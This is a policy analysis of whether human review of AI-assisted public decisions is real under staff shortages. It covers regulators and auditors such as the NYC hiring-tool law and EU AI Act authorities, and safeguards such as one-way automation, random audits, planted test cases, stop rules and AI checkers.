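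A judge who reads a draft carefully can catch a muddled argument or a misquoted law, but has to open the file to discover that the draft leaves out a witness who supported the losing side. This judge has the expertise to find the error and the authority to correct it, and lacks only the time, so training would help very little. But even the slow method gives 500 more people a decision each year than the court managed without AI, so the shortage of judges is also a reason to want the software.

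The clinic has a different problem, a lack of time. Suppose a single clinical officer, a health worker who diagnoses and treats patients without being a doctor, sees 60 people in a seven-hour day, or seven minutes each. The clinic then introduces software that suggests a diagnosis, and considering each suggestion takes two minutes. The officer can either cut the rest of the consultation to five minutes or see about 47 patients a day, leaving 13 untreated or waiting until the next day.

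More time wouldn't solve this clinic's whole problem. It wants the software because no specialist is nearby, which also means no specialist can recognise bad advice. Wrong advice misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistani ChatGPT trial, and the clinical officer has less time than they had and probably less training. But unlike those doctors, the officer can examine the patient and ask another question.

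The clinic might also never learn that the advice was wrong. A patient who doesn't get better may go to a hospital in the next town or not seek further care, and unless somebody follows up, the case looks like a success in the clinic's records.

Training is harder to arrange at a small clinic. A 20-hour course would take the officer away for almost three working days, the time needed for about 170 consultations. The hypothetical benefits office could send its reviewers in turn, but a clinic with one officer would have to close during the course.

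### A skills shortage is not a detection rate

To know whether review works in an office, one needs the reviewer's time per case and the share of wrong outputs the reviewer recognises. Neither measure is among the eight safeguards that AI Analytics counts in the American inventory or the indicators that Mian lists for British departments. Agencies could measure both in testing before deployment, and some may do so. European employment services also seem to have little hard data on results. Tuite notes that a 2025 report by their network judged the success of AI by "soft" indicators, such as users' experiences.

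Reviewers' time is fairly easy to measure because case-handling software often records it. The rate at which reviewers detect errors is harder to measure, and the Allegheny County study was possible only because a technical fault had produced wrong scores.

Without these two measurements, a shortage of specialists doesn't prove that review fails. A welfare office with half of its data posts vacant might still have experienced caseworkers who get half an hour for each file, while another office might employ excellent engineers but give its caseworkers two minutes per file. Reviewers in the second office would probably miss more errors, even though the office would look better in a survey of AI skills.

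The staff shortage makes it likely that nobody will notice an error the software repeats across thousands of cases, because finding it takes someone who can analyse the data as a whole. It also makes it less likely that anyone has tested the reviewers. The vacancies in Britain and the departures from the IRS are therefore good evidence of weak supervision of whole systems, but only indirect evidence of how well an officer reviews a single file.

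## Can regulators and auditors tell whether review is real?

Inspectors checking whether an office's reviewers catch mistakes rarely see review times or detection rates. They more often receive a written policy, the name of a responsible official and a list of people who attended a course, all of which an office can have even if nobody reads the files.

### What counts as evidence of real review

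| Record | What an inspector can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and named reviewer | Who is supposed to check what | The person may have no time or no power |
| Training record | Who attended | Attendance doesn't show that anyone can spot an error |
| Staffing and number of cases | The most time a case can get on average | Staff may not use the time they have |
| Log of time per case | Whether reviewers approve files in seconds | A reviewer can leave a file open during lunch |
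| Overrides and accepted cases, checked again | Whether reviewers were right | The second checker may make the same mistakes |
| Results on seeded test cases | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Staffing is the easiest of these to check. From the imagined benefits office's staff hours and caseload alone, an inspector can calculate that reviewers have at most 12 minutes per file on average, and the office can't improve that figure by rewriting its policy. The calculation can show that reviewers don't have enough time for proper review, but it can't show that they review files properly when they do.

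Logs can expose a false account of who decided, as Michigan's did. Rereading finished files is a more direct check, but it is slow. If the benefits office's software is wrong in 5% of cases and hurried reviewers catch 40% of the errors, about 3% of the recommendations they accept are wrong. If careful reviewers catch 70%, the figure is about 1.6%. An inspector who rereads 100 accepted files would expect to find three errors in the first case and one or two in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the two groups apart. Distinguishing them reasonably reliably takes more than 500 files, or over 250 hours at 30 minutes each. If the inspector instead seeded the caseload with 50 test cases, each containing a known error, the hurried reviewers would catch about 20 and the careful ones about 35.

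A policy can also look precise without fixing how much review takes place. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as the wording of the instructions. All eight were 68% to 70% accurate. Yorke then applied the same rule to each set-up, flagging an output for review by a person if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41% under another.

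At the benefits office, the same sentence in the policy could therefore mean as few as 108 reviews a month or as many as 4,920. At 30 minutes each, 108 reviews would take 54 hours, and 4,920 would take 2,460 hours, slightly more than the office has. Part of the spread comes from how Yorke extracted the scores, because in some set-ups the score could come from a point before the model had reached its answer. But an office could easily make the same choice without noticing, and an inspector who read only the policy would not find out.

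Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU documents that set out how public bodies should check AI. Both sets call for testing and oversight, but they don't consistently call for anyone to report how outputs reach reviewers. The British documents mostly have public bodies check their own use of AI, while the EU documents give much of the testing to providers and let them choose important measures and pass marks.

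### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has regulated AI in hiring since July 2023, and the results show how hard it is for a regulator to find out what happens inside a company. Local Law 144, which doesn't require human review, forbids employers from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that ranks applicants, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains.

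Whether the law applies still depends on what human reviewers do. The city limited it to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weights more than any other criterion, or uses to overrule conclusions that people reached from other evidence. For example, an employer needs no audit if it says that the software's score counts for 30% of the decision and the CV and the interview for 35% each. A competitor using the same software does need one if it gives the score 40% and the other two 30% each.

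To test the first employer's claim, the city would have to find out how much weight recruiters give the score. Even an honest employer may not know this. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the AI's recommendations swayed even some participants who had rated them as poor.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers for signs of compliance, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, some may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, and some may have an audit they would prefer not to publish. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these is true, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up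 survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Auditors compare groups by an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

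Employers have a reason to do this. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result is legal under it, but publishing one could help someone sue for discrimination. A duty to publish reviewers' detection rates could have the same effect. An office that found its reviewers caught 40% of errors would have to publish evidence that applicants' lawyers could use against it, while an office that never measured would have nothing to disclose. A regulator would therefore have to require the measurement as well as its publication, and perhaps specify the method. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

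### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, relying mainly on complaints. On its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report an employer that used a tool without meeting the requirements. To file a report, a rejected applicant has to know that software scored the application, that the law covers it and that the audit is missing. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints as of its publication.

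In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the DCWP's first two years of enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the DCWP. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the DCWP received very few complaints and had not checked whether its intake system was capturing them. The department could not tell whether the low number of complaints meant that employers were complying.

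The DCWP had also examined the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real violations and included the one the DCWP found, the DCWP's detection rate was about 6%. Some of the 17 may not be violations, so the true rate could be higher, but a few doubtful cases would not explain the gap. A regulator could test a benefits office the same way, by giving the same files to a second team and comparing the results.

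A shortage of expertise doesn't fully account for the misses. The DCWP admitted its technical skills were limited, but it had an arrangement to get help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. DLA Piper reports that it didn't consult that office when deciding about potential violations, and didn't use its own enforcement workbook either. The DCWP also had weak legal tools, since *Null Compliance* points out that the law doesn't let it investigate on its own initiative. But anyone can read an audit on a public website, and the city missed most of what the Comptroller found there.

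A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from the New York model. It covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, which should make it harder for employers to avoid the law by adding a human. But Cunningham and Witt explain that the law requires notices but not bias audits, so officials will have less evidence to check.

### Who will check in Europe?

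The EU's AI Act makes national market surveillance authorities, which traditionally check that products on sale are safe and lawful, responsible for checking high-risk AI systems. Member states had to name theirs by 2 August 2025. As of June 2026, nine of the 27 had designated both this authority and the one that approves testing bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had designated neither.

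Other counts differ. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, says the European Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries in March 2026. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counts 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway that September. Some of the increase may be real progress over the summer. But Cabas Arráiz also lists Austria's and Belgium's telecoms regulators, which the Future of Life Institute described in June as likely choices that had not yet been appointed. Sources also disagree about Denmark. The Institute counts it among the nine because a Danish law named three authorities in 2025, but *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026), a newspaper report from August, says the country had still not appointed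 a national supervisor. The 2025 law may not cover all the duties that have started since.

A named authority may also lack the staff to do its work. Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026 and gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, according to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur*. Four weeks later, Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* ("supervision without supervisors"), reported that the government planned no further posts in the agency's digital services and platforms area. The agency had taken on several new digital laws, and its staffing was now far below its calculated need. The AI Act requires member states to give the authorities that enforce it adequate technical, financial and human resources, so Germany may be falling short of its own legal duty.

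*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that tight budgets and staffing had hampered enforcement at EU level, and that the Commission's AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit. These findings have little bearing on welfare offices, because the AI Office mainly supervises large general-purpose models, while national authorities will supervise most of the systems that public bodies use to decide about people.

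The duty to appoint competent reviewers for stand-alone high-risk systems starts in December 2027, so no authority has yet failed to enforce it. The greater concern is what evidence authorities will examine. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes their power to see providers' documentation, data sets and source code, and says complaints are expected to make an essential contribution. The providers' materials don't show how long an officer spent on a file, because the deployer has that information. Deployers must keep logs for six months, but a complaint could easily take longer than that to reach an inspector, and the logs may not record what the reviewer did.

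All 27 countries have also named bodies to protect fundamental rights, which can demand any documentation the Act requires. If an office has documented only a policy and a list of names, the bodies will receive only those.

The European Data Protection Supervisor is the authority for the EU's own institutions, and it can also impose fines. It may be the best prepared of the authorities named so far to ask about working conditions, given its briefing on human oversight.

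### A case that turned on evidence

Data protection authorities already enforce the restriction on solely automated decisions. In 2024 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed their staff and reported that many of the authorities lacked the people and technical expertise for their growing list of duties. Denmark and Malta have also made their data protection authorities responsible for enforcing part of the AI Act, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands plan to do the same.

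The clearest ruling on whether human involvement was real came in a case that drivers brought against Uber in the Netherlands. Uber said that software alone did not deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, because two members of a specialist team had to agree first. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in 2023, noting that Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge those employees had. The judges regarded the employees' role as little more than symbolic.

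The appeal judges had no seeded tests or detection rates. They reached their conclusion because they expected the company to prove that the review was real, and a description of the procedure was not enough. A regulator with few inspectors could do the same by asking deployers for evidence and treating missing evidence as a failure, without investigating how every deployer's reviewers work. But the drivers needed two rounds of litigation, which few benefit claimants could afford. The Dutch data protection authority did not fine Uber for its deactivations until 2026, about four years after the period the fine covered.

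### What audit offices can do

Public audit offices can investigate without a complaint, and they can usually demand records from the bodies they audit. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms the Dutch government used and found that six did not meet basic requirements. The problems included poor control over how an algorithm performed, possible bias and weak protection against unauthorised access.

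The audit covered governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics. It was broader than most regulators have attempted, and it shows that an audit office can examine systems in use and publish unwelcome results. But most of these requirements concern the algorithm and its management. An algorithm could meet all of them while the staff who use it approve every output, so a pass doesn't establish whether the three algorithms that received one had effective reviewers.

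The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have also written a joint guide, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. Much of it is about testing the model and its data, and auditors need some data science to use it. That is a serious obstacle for any audit office, in a rich or poor country, that can't compete with private salaries. Checking human review takes less technical skill. An auditor who has never trained a model can still divide reviewers' hours by the number of cases, look at when approvals happened and ask an experienced caseworker to redo a sample. An audit office in a country with few data scientists could start with these checks.

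### Does a duty that nobody can verify become paperwork?

If outsiders can't tell whether review is real, the argument goes, institutions have an incentive to stop doing it. Real review costs money every month, and a careful office gets no credit for the expense if it looks the same as one that signs everything. Eventually it will face pressure to cut the expense and keep only the policy and the signature, which an inspector can see. New York's record fits this account fairly well, since the posted audits were mostly favourable and the city rarely checked employers' claims that the law didn't apply to them.

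Yorke draws on research into "management-based regulation", where the law requires organisations to design their own controls because they know their work better than the regulator does. A hospital and a tax office need different kinds of review, so there is a good case for letting them choose the method rather than having legislators prescribe every detail. But the regulator then needs the capacity to examine what they chose. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to score the policies of seven countries and the EU, including whether institutions could carry them out. Prabhakar and colleagues state that the framework assesses what policies provide on paper and does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

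A regulator could audit a few well-chosen institutions and rely on the threat of an audit to make the rest more careful, as tax authorities do. Whether this would work here depends on the quality of the audits as much as on their number. New York's maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a full year. Suppose the city examined one employer in 100 each year and noticed one violation in 17, roughly its record in the Comptroller's sample. An employer that ignored the law for a year would then face an expected fine of about $320. If the city noticed every violation at the same employers, the expected fine would be about $5,500. Poor audits may also do harm, because an office that has passed one can cite it when somebody complains.

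Even $5,500 is small compared with the cost of real review. The benefits office would have to hire 30 people to give each file half an hour, and no plausible fine would make hiring them the cheaper option. Fines are also a weak deterrent for public bodies, since the money moves from one part of the state's budget to another. Ignoring an order to stop using the system, or to reopen every decision that went through it, would cost far more.

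Some evidence suggests that a single audit can have an effect. After the Comptroller's report, the DCWP agreed to carry out most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations would at least let an official ask a recruiter what happens when a tool's score and the job interview disagree. Law firms also changed their tone, and Cunningham and Witt warn employers that "quiet enforcement activity should not be read as low exposure". But lawyers who sell compliance advice have a reason to stress the danger, and the DCWP's commitments are still promises. One of the employers that replied to the *Null Compliance* survey had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York before the city had done much enforcement. Repeating the students' search would show whether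 other employers have started to comply since the audit.

The reply is therefore most convincing where the regulator can see what it has to judge. For human review, the regulator would ask a few offices each year for their staffing, their time logs and the results of tests on their reviewers, without announcing its choices in advance. An office that already tests its reviewers could answer within days. If an office has never done so, it would have to admit it, and the regulator could then run the test itself.

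## Which safeguards work with little reviewer time?

The benefits office needs 50 reviewers to give every case half an hour, and it has 20. If it can't hire more, it can still decide how its reviewers spend their 2,400 hours a month. It can let the software settle some cases alone, send reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong, or limit how many cases reach them. It can also use a small part of that time to measure how often the software and the reviewers fail, though this does little for a family whose case was decided wrongly.

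### Automatic approval, human refusal

Under one-way automation, software may grant a request but only a person may refuse it. Reviewers spend no time on easy approvals, and nobody loses a benefit because of unread software output.

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, uses a partial version of this when it renews coverage. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter from the federal agency in charge, explains that a state must first try to renew each person's coverage using information it already has, such as income data. If that information is enough, the person doesn't have to do anything. Otherwise, the state sends them a form.

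In March 2026, 6.2 million people in Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) were due for renewal. States renewed coverage for 48% of them using existing data, with state rates ranging from 9% to 84%, according to CMS's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026). Staff still handle some of the renewals based on existing data, but 29 states reported that their systems completed more than half of these automatically, according to Georgetown CCF's *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025).

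If the benefits office automatically approved 48% of cases, 6,240 would remain for the reviewers, who could spend 23 minutes on each instead of 12. At 60%, they could spend the full half-hour on each remaining case. At 9%, they would gain about a minute per case.

Two states recently lost much of their automatic route. After the pandemic, temporary federal waivers had let states renew more people without a form, for example because they already qualified for food aid. The waivers expired in June 2025, and California and New Hampshire did not keep most of these shortcuts. Georgetown CCF's *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) compares the quarters before and after:

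| | California before | California after | New Hampshire before | New Hampshire after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed from existing data | 78.0% | 35.7% | 74.4% | 26.8% |
| Renewed by any route | 90.8% | 69.2% | 86.6% | 64.2% |

Renewals by form replaced only about half of the lost automatic renewals. Some people who dropped out may no longer have qualified, and others may still have been waiting for a decision. But no other state's automatic renewal rate fell by more than 10 percentage points, so the change in procedure most likely caused this state's drop. This is good field evidence that automatic approval keeps people covered and saves staff time.

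In Medicaid, the safeguard fails when someone doesn't return the form, because they lose coverage even though nobody has decided that they don't qualify. In March 2026 this and other procedural reasons ended coverage for 15% of the people due for renewal, about 930,000. States found only 5% ineligible based on a returned form. In 2023 CMS learned that some states were also treating each household as a unit. These states often had enough data to renew the children but not their parents, because children qualify at much higher family incomes than adults. They sent one form for the whole household, and if nobody returned it, the children lost coverage too.

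Finland's benefits agency, Kela, has a similar gap. It automates decisions with fixed legal rules and no machine learning, and it tells people how to appeal, but it cancels certain benefits automatically when a customer doesn't answer a request for information. One-way automation protects people only if a missing reply goes to a reviewer, who can try another source or phone the customer. The rule must also cover the amount, because a grant of $150 to a family entitled to $300 is partly a refusal, and no reviewer would see it under a simple yes-or-no rule.

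Automation that adds paperwork can work against the purpose of one-way automation. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) studied Indiana, where IBM took over the remote processing of applications in two-thirds of counties. A year later, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food aid, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid, with larger falls in poorer counties.

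Canada applies the one-way principle to immigration. The immigration department's own account, *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, describes a tool that approves the eligibility part of routine visitor applications. The tool never refuses an application or recommends refusal, and an officer still does the security checks and makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* describes a similar process for applications from spouses.

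An officer may still wonder why the tool didn't approve a file. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a University of Toronto study that describes automated sorting as shaping outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. IRCC replies, in effect, that officers approve most of the visitor files they receive. IRCC could reduce the problem by also sending officers some files that the tool would have approved, so that they can infer less from receiving a file.

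### Which cases should a person read?

Selective review leaves some cases unread and gives reviewers enough time for the rest. Suppose the office's software estimates how likely each case is to be wrong, and reviewers spend half an hour on each of the 4,800 it rates most likely to be wrong. If those cases contain 80% of the month's 600 errors, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the cases they read, they catch 336 (480 × 0.7), compared with 240 when they rush through every case.

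A full review finds 70% of the errors in the cases it covers, so selective review beats rushing only if the selected cases contain more than about 57% of all errors (240/420). Random selection would capture 40% of errors, so the scores have to be a good deal better than chance, though they needn't be excellent.

Yorke's experiment with questions to British prime ministers shows how easily a selection rule can miss most errors. With the default set-up, the confidence threshold flagged 36.0% of outputs. Accuracy was 83.6% among the unflagged outputs and 69.6% overall, so the flagged outputs contained about 65% of the errors. When Yorke had the model reason step by step before answering, the same threshold flagged only 0.9% of outputs. Even if all of those were wrong, they made up only 3% of the errors.

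The table applies these shares to the benefits office, again assuming that a full review catches 70% of errors.

| How the office selects cases | Cases reviewed in full | Share of errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4,800 | 40% | 168 |
| Good risk scores (assumed) | 4,800 | 80% | 336 |
| As in Yorke's default set-up | 4,320 | 65% | 275 |
| As in Yorke's step-by-step set-up | 108 | At most 3% | At most 12 |

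The office shouldn't expect these exact shares, because sorting questions by topic is a different task from checking benefits and about 30% of Yorke's outputs were wrong. In the last row, the office would also have more than 2,300 hours left over without knowing where to use them. Yorke's results are a reason to measure how many errors a selection rule catches before relying on it.

Chohlas-Wood ran a more realistic test on food aid, although only in simulation, comparing ways to choose what experienced staff recheck before a US state pays out. A risk model can rank whole cases, an AI tool can flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, or staff can use both. The simulation used real payment errors found by federal quality control, with two years of records to train the risk model and a third year to test it.

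Twenty-seven of the 49 jurisdictions in the simulation started at or above the 6% payment error rate that will trigger financial penalties. Flags and risk scores together brought 26 of those below 6%, risk scores alone 25, and flags alone 19. Where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much in the median jurisdiction.

This did not involve a working AI tool, and much of the saving comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the tool would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags would be real. A reviewer would take five minutes to check each flag and would correct 80% of the real errors, or about one error every eight minutes. Without flags, a reviewer would spend ten minutes on each part of a case and have a 50% chance of correcting any error there. If one part in ten contains an error, a correction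 would take more than three hours on average. The combination still stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time.

An AI tool that reads the file can't find a job that the applicant never mentioned. In the simulation, flags alone quickly brought California under 6% but left Massachusetts above it, because the tool couldn't detect the remaining errors. A risk-scoring model trained on quality control records can learn to predict payment errors but not wrongful refusals, because those records cover only households that receive food aid. An office that relied on its scores could assign reviewers to overpaid families' files and leave those of refused families unread.

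### Limiting how many cases arrive

Naito proposes a cap on the time reviewers spend, for example 100 hours a week for a team of patent examiners. Work they can't finish properly in that time waits until the next week. To set the cap, the institution would compare workloads with error rates in its own records and stay below the workload at which errors start to rise.

The cap keeps reviewers from being overloaded, but it can let the queue grow. At the benefits office, a cap that protected half-hour reviews would let 4,800 cases through each month and add 7,200 to the queue. After six months, 43,200 households would be waiting, which is nine months of work, and for a family that needs food this week, the delay could be as harmful as a refusal.

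For patent offices and similar bodies, Naito would combine the cap with a limit on submissions per person and extra hurdles for long or complex ones. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the full design delayed overload from year five to year eight in the median case. If applicants learned to get around the complexity rules within about six years, the full design did better than strengthening supervision alone in fewer than half of the runs.

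Applicants seem to adapt. When the European Patent Office raised fees for long lists of claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The US office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and withdrew it two years later after a court challenge. Naito describes the design as a way to gain time.

A better option for a welfare office is to restrict the software instead of applicants. The office can cap the payments the software may hold, or the debts it may propose, at the number its staff can examine properly. Australia had something like this before Robodebt, when staff pursued only as many income discrepancies as they could check. Such a cap at least keeps an accusation from reaching someone before a person has looked at it. The argument for it rests on reasoning and one country's history.

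### Random audit samples

An office can estimate how often its system is wrong by thoroughly checking a random sample of cases. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 149 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error, since the chance of including none is 0.98^149, or about 5%.

Estimating the error rate takes a larger sample. For a rate of about 5%, to within two percentage points and with 95% confidence, the number of cases is

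n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 457.

At half an hour each, 149 cases take 75 hours, or 3% of the office's monthly capacity, and 457 cases take 229 hours, or 10%. A ministry with a million cases a month would need samples of almost the same size, so large institutions need especially little reviewer time relative to their caseload.

This calculation holds only if auditors notice every error. If they find only 70%, the office needs 213 cases instead of 149, and a true error rate of 5% looks like 3.5%. Auditors should therefore examine each case more thoroughly than in an ordinary review, even if they cover fewer cases.

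American food aid has relied on sample audits for years. As Chohlas-Wood describes, each state draws a random sample of recipient households every month. Auditors reread the files, interview people again and collect new evidence, and the federal government uses the results to estimate the state's error rate. The agencies evidently have the capacity for these audits, even though they can't double-check every case.

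A small random sample is enough to reveal that a system is very inaccurate. Michigan eventually reversed 85% of its automatic fraud findings, so ten cases drawn at random would probably have included eight or nine wrong ones. But the auditor would have had to check whether each person had committed fraud, because an auditor who checked only whether the software had followed the agency's rules might have passed all ten.

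An audit doesn't help people whose cases it leaves out unless the institution uses the findings to reopen similar cases. A sample of 457 from the benefits office would contain about 23 of the month's 600 errors, leaving out 577 affected households. The EDPS makes the same objection and adds that the harm may already have happened when the auditor opens the file. It also warns that errors affecting a small group can go unnoticed. If 3% of applicants are seasonal workers, the sample will include about 14 of them, too few to tell whether the software gets their wages wrong twice as often as other people's. The office can draw extra cases from such groups, but only if it has thought to check them.

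Sampling unread cases can also show whether selective review works. If the risk scores capture 80% of errors, about 1.7% of the unread cases are wrong, and a sample of 149 would contain two or three errors. If the scores are no better than chance, it would contain seven or eight.

### Planted errors

Unlike random audits, which measure the system, seeded test cases measure the reviewers. The EDPS describes an airport security method called Threat Image Projection, in which screening equipment adds realistic but fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. This is meant to keep them alert when real threats almost never appear. The EDPS gives no figures for how much the method improves detection, so the example is stronger evidence that institutions can use planted errors in daily work than that doing so makes reviewers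 better.

The best field evidence for measurement alone is still the technical fault in Allegheny County, which let researchers see that staff resisted some wrong scores. A benefits office could plant errors deliberately to measure how many its reviewers catch. Fifty test cases a month would take its hurried reviewers ten hours in total. If they caught 20, the office could estimate its detection rate at about 40%, give or take 14 points. That would be precise enough to show that the rate is well below 70%, but managers couldn't use the results to rank staff because each reviewer would see only two or three test cases. Ranking staff would take about 1,000 test cases a month.

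Keeping reviewers alert also takes more planted cases than measuring their performance does. If better software made errors in 1% of cases, the office would have to plant about 500 cases with errors each month to bring the share of wrong cases back to 5%. Reviewing them would take 100 hours at 12 minutes each. The blood-cell experiments suggest that reviewers might then catch a larger share of real errors too, but nobody seems to have tested this with benefit files.

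A fake benefits file is harder to make than a fake X-ray. Someone has to write consistent payslips and letters, keep the case out of the payment system, and plant the kinds of mistakes the software makes. If the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones, reviewers will look better than they are. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes and tell their colleagues. Staff can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so an office also needs random audits.

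### Testing people and software together

Offices usually test software before they buy it, but they can't tell from its accuracy what reviewers will do with its output. In a joint test, reviewers work through past cases with known answers, using real outputs from the system, under the time limits and rules they will have at work. They should also review some cases without the software, so the office can tell whether review with the software is better than what it did before.

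The benefits office could settle its most important uncertainty this way. Its choice between rushing every case and reviewing some in full depends on the assumption that reviewers catch 40% of wrong outputs in 12 minutes and 70% in 30. If each of the 20 reviewers worked through 30 test cases at each speed, the test would take 420 hours, a little over a sixth of one month's capacity. With wrong outputs in 30% of the cases, there would be 180 at each speed, enough to estimate each detection rate to within about seven percentage points if reviewers have fairly similar detection rates. The main requirement is a supply of past cases with reliable answers, which the random audit can provide.

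A British government testing framework, one of the documents Yorke analysed, recommends checking whether non-technical users can spot invented or biased content and whether the override mechanisms work. Chohlas-Wood proposes first comparing AI flags with human assessments, then running pilots that record how quickly and accurately reviewers handle flags in their normal work. The Los Angeles chatbot experiment shows that such a test is feasible with working caseworkers. Evidence is lacking that offices make fewer mistakes after testing reviewers and software together.

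Test results are probably somewhat better than those of everyday review, because participants may be more careful than usual during a test and finding so many errors may keep them alert. The results can also go out of date. When Yorke ran an unchanged set-up five times on the same 1,200 questions, the model's answers to 65 of them changed at least once, and a new version of the software could change far more. An office should repeat at least part of the test after each major update.

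A test is useless if nobody has to act on the results. Australia's pilots of Robodebt had shown that most people would not respond to its letters, but the government went ahead with the scheme anyway.

### When should the system stop?

A stop rule sets out in advance which result will halt the system and who must halt it. The limit is easier to agree on before managers have paid for the software, because afterward they can easily find reasons to delay. Gaube and colleagues include monitoring against preset thresholds in what they call systemic oversight. The EU AI Act imposes a duty to suspend a risky system but sets no numerical threshold.

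The benefits office could use its monthly audit to decide when to stop, which would take no reviewer time beyond the audit itself. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 5% and stops if 35 or more of the 457 sampled cases are wrong. If the true rate stayed at 5%, chance alone would trigger the rule in about one month out of a hundred. If the rate doubled to 10%, the rule would have about a 96% chance of triggering in the first month.

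Complaints and appeals take even less time to count, but they are poor triggers where offices are short of staff. Georgetown CCF reports that in the first quarter of 2026 callers gave up on more than one in five calls to Medicaid call centres in 13 states. People who can't get through can't complain by phone, so a rule based on complaints may fail in the most overloaded offices. A high rate of abandoned calls could also be a trigger.

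The response to the Medicaid household error is a practical example of a stop. On 30 August 2023 CMS told every state to test its renewal system and report within two weeks. States with the fault had to pause the affected terminations at once and restore coverage from the date it had ended, without asking people to prove they had qualified in the meantime. According to CBS News, 29 states and the District of Columbia reported the problem, and about 500,000 people regained coverage. The regulator acted after learning of the fault, so this is field evidence for stopping, but not for a threshold set in advance.

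Stopping software creates work, which is the main difficulty for an office that bought it to save staff time. CMS allowed for this by letting states check each affected household by hand, suspend renewals, or extend coverage for up to 12 months while they repaired their systems. The extension suited states with too many households to check. A benefits office could similarly keep paying existing recipients while its software is stopped. New applicants are harder to protect because they have no payment to continue, and without a plan for them the office will be reluctant to use its own rule for stopping the software.

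### Can a second AI check the first?

A second AI system can read every output and takes no reviewer time until it raises a flag. However, it helps only with errors that the two systems don't share.

Yorke's results give some idea of how many errors models might share. On 191 of 1,199 questions, all eight GPT-4o set-ups gave the same answer and disagreed with the human coders. Judged against the coders, each set-up was wrong about 30% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, all eight would have been wrong together on fewer than one question. The default set-up made about 364 errors, and more than half of them would have passed a check that required all eight to agree. Some of the 191 may be questions with two reasonable answers, and models from different companies might share fewer errors. But an office that asks a model to check its own work, or buys the checker from the same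 provider, should expect the check to miss many errors.

Naito's more basic objection is that an accountable person who approves an output because an AI checker passed it has certified something nobody reviewed, and somebody still has to verify the checker. The objection is sound where the checker replaces the person, but less convincing if the checker can only add cases to the reviewers' pile, because every case that would have reached a person still does. The office can also verify the checker the same way as the first system, with random audits and planted errors.

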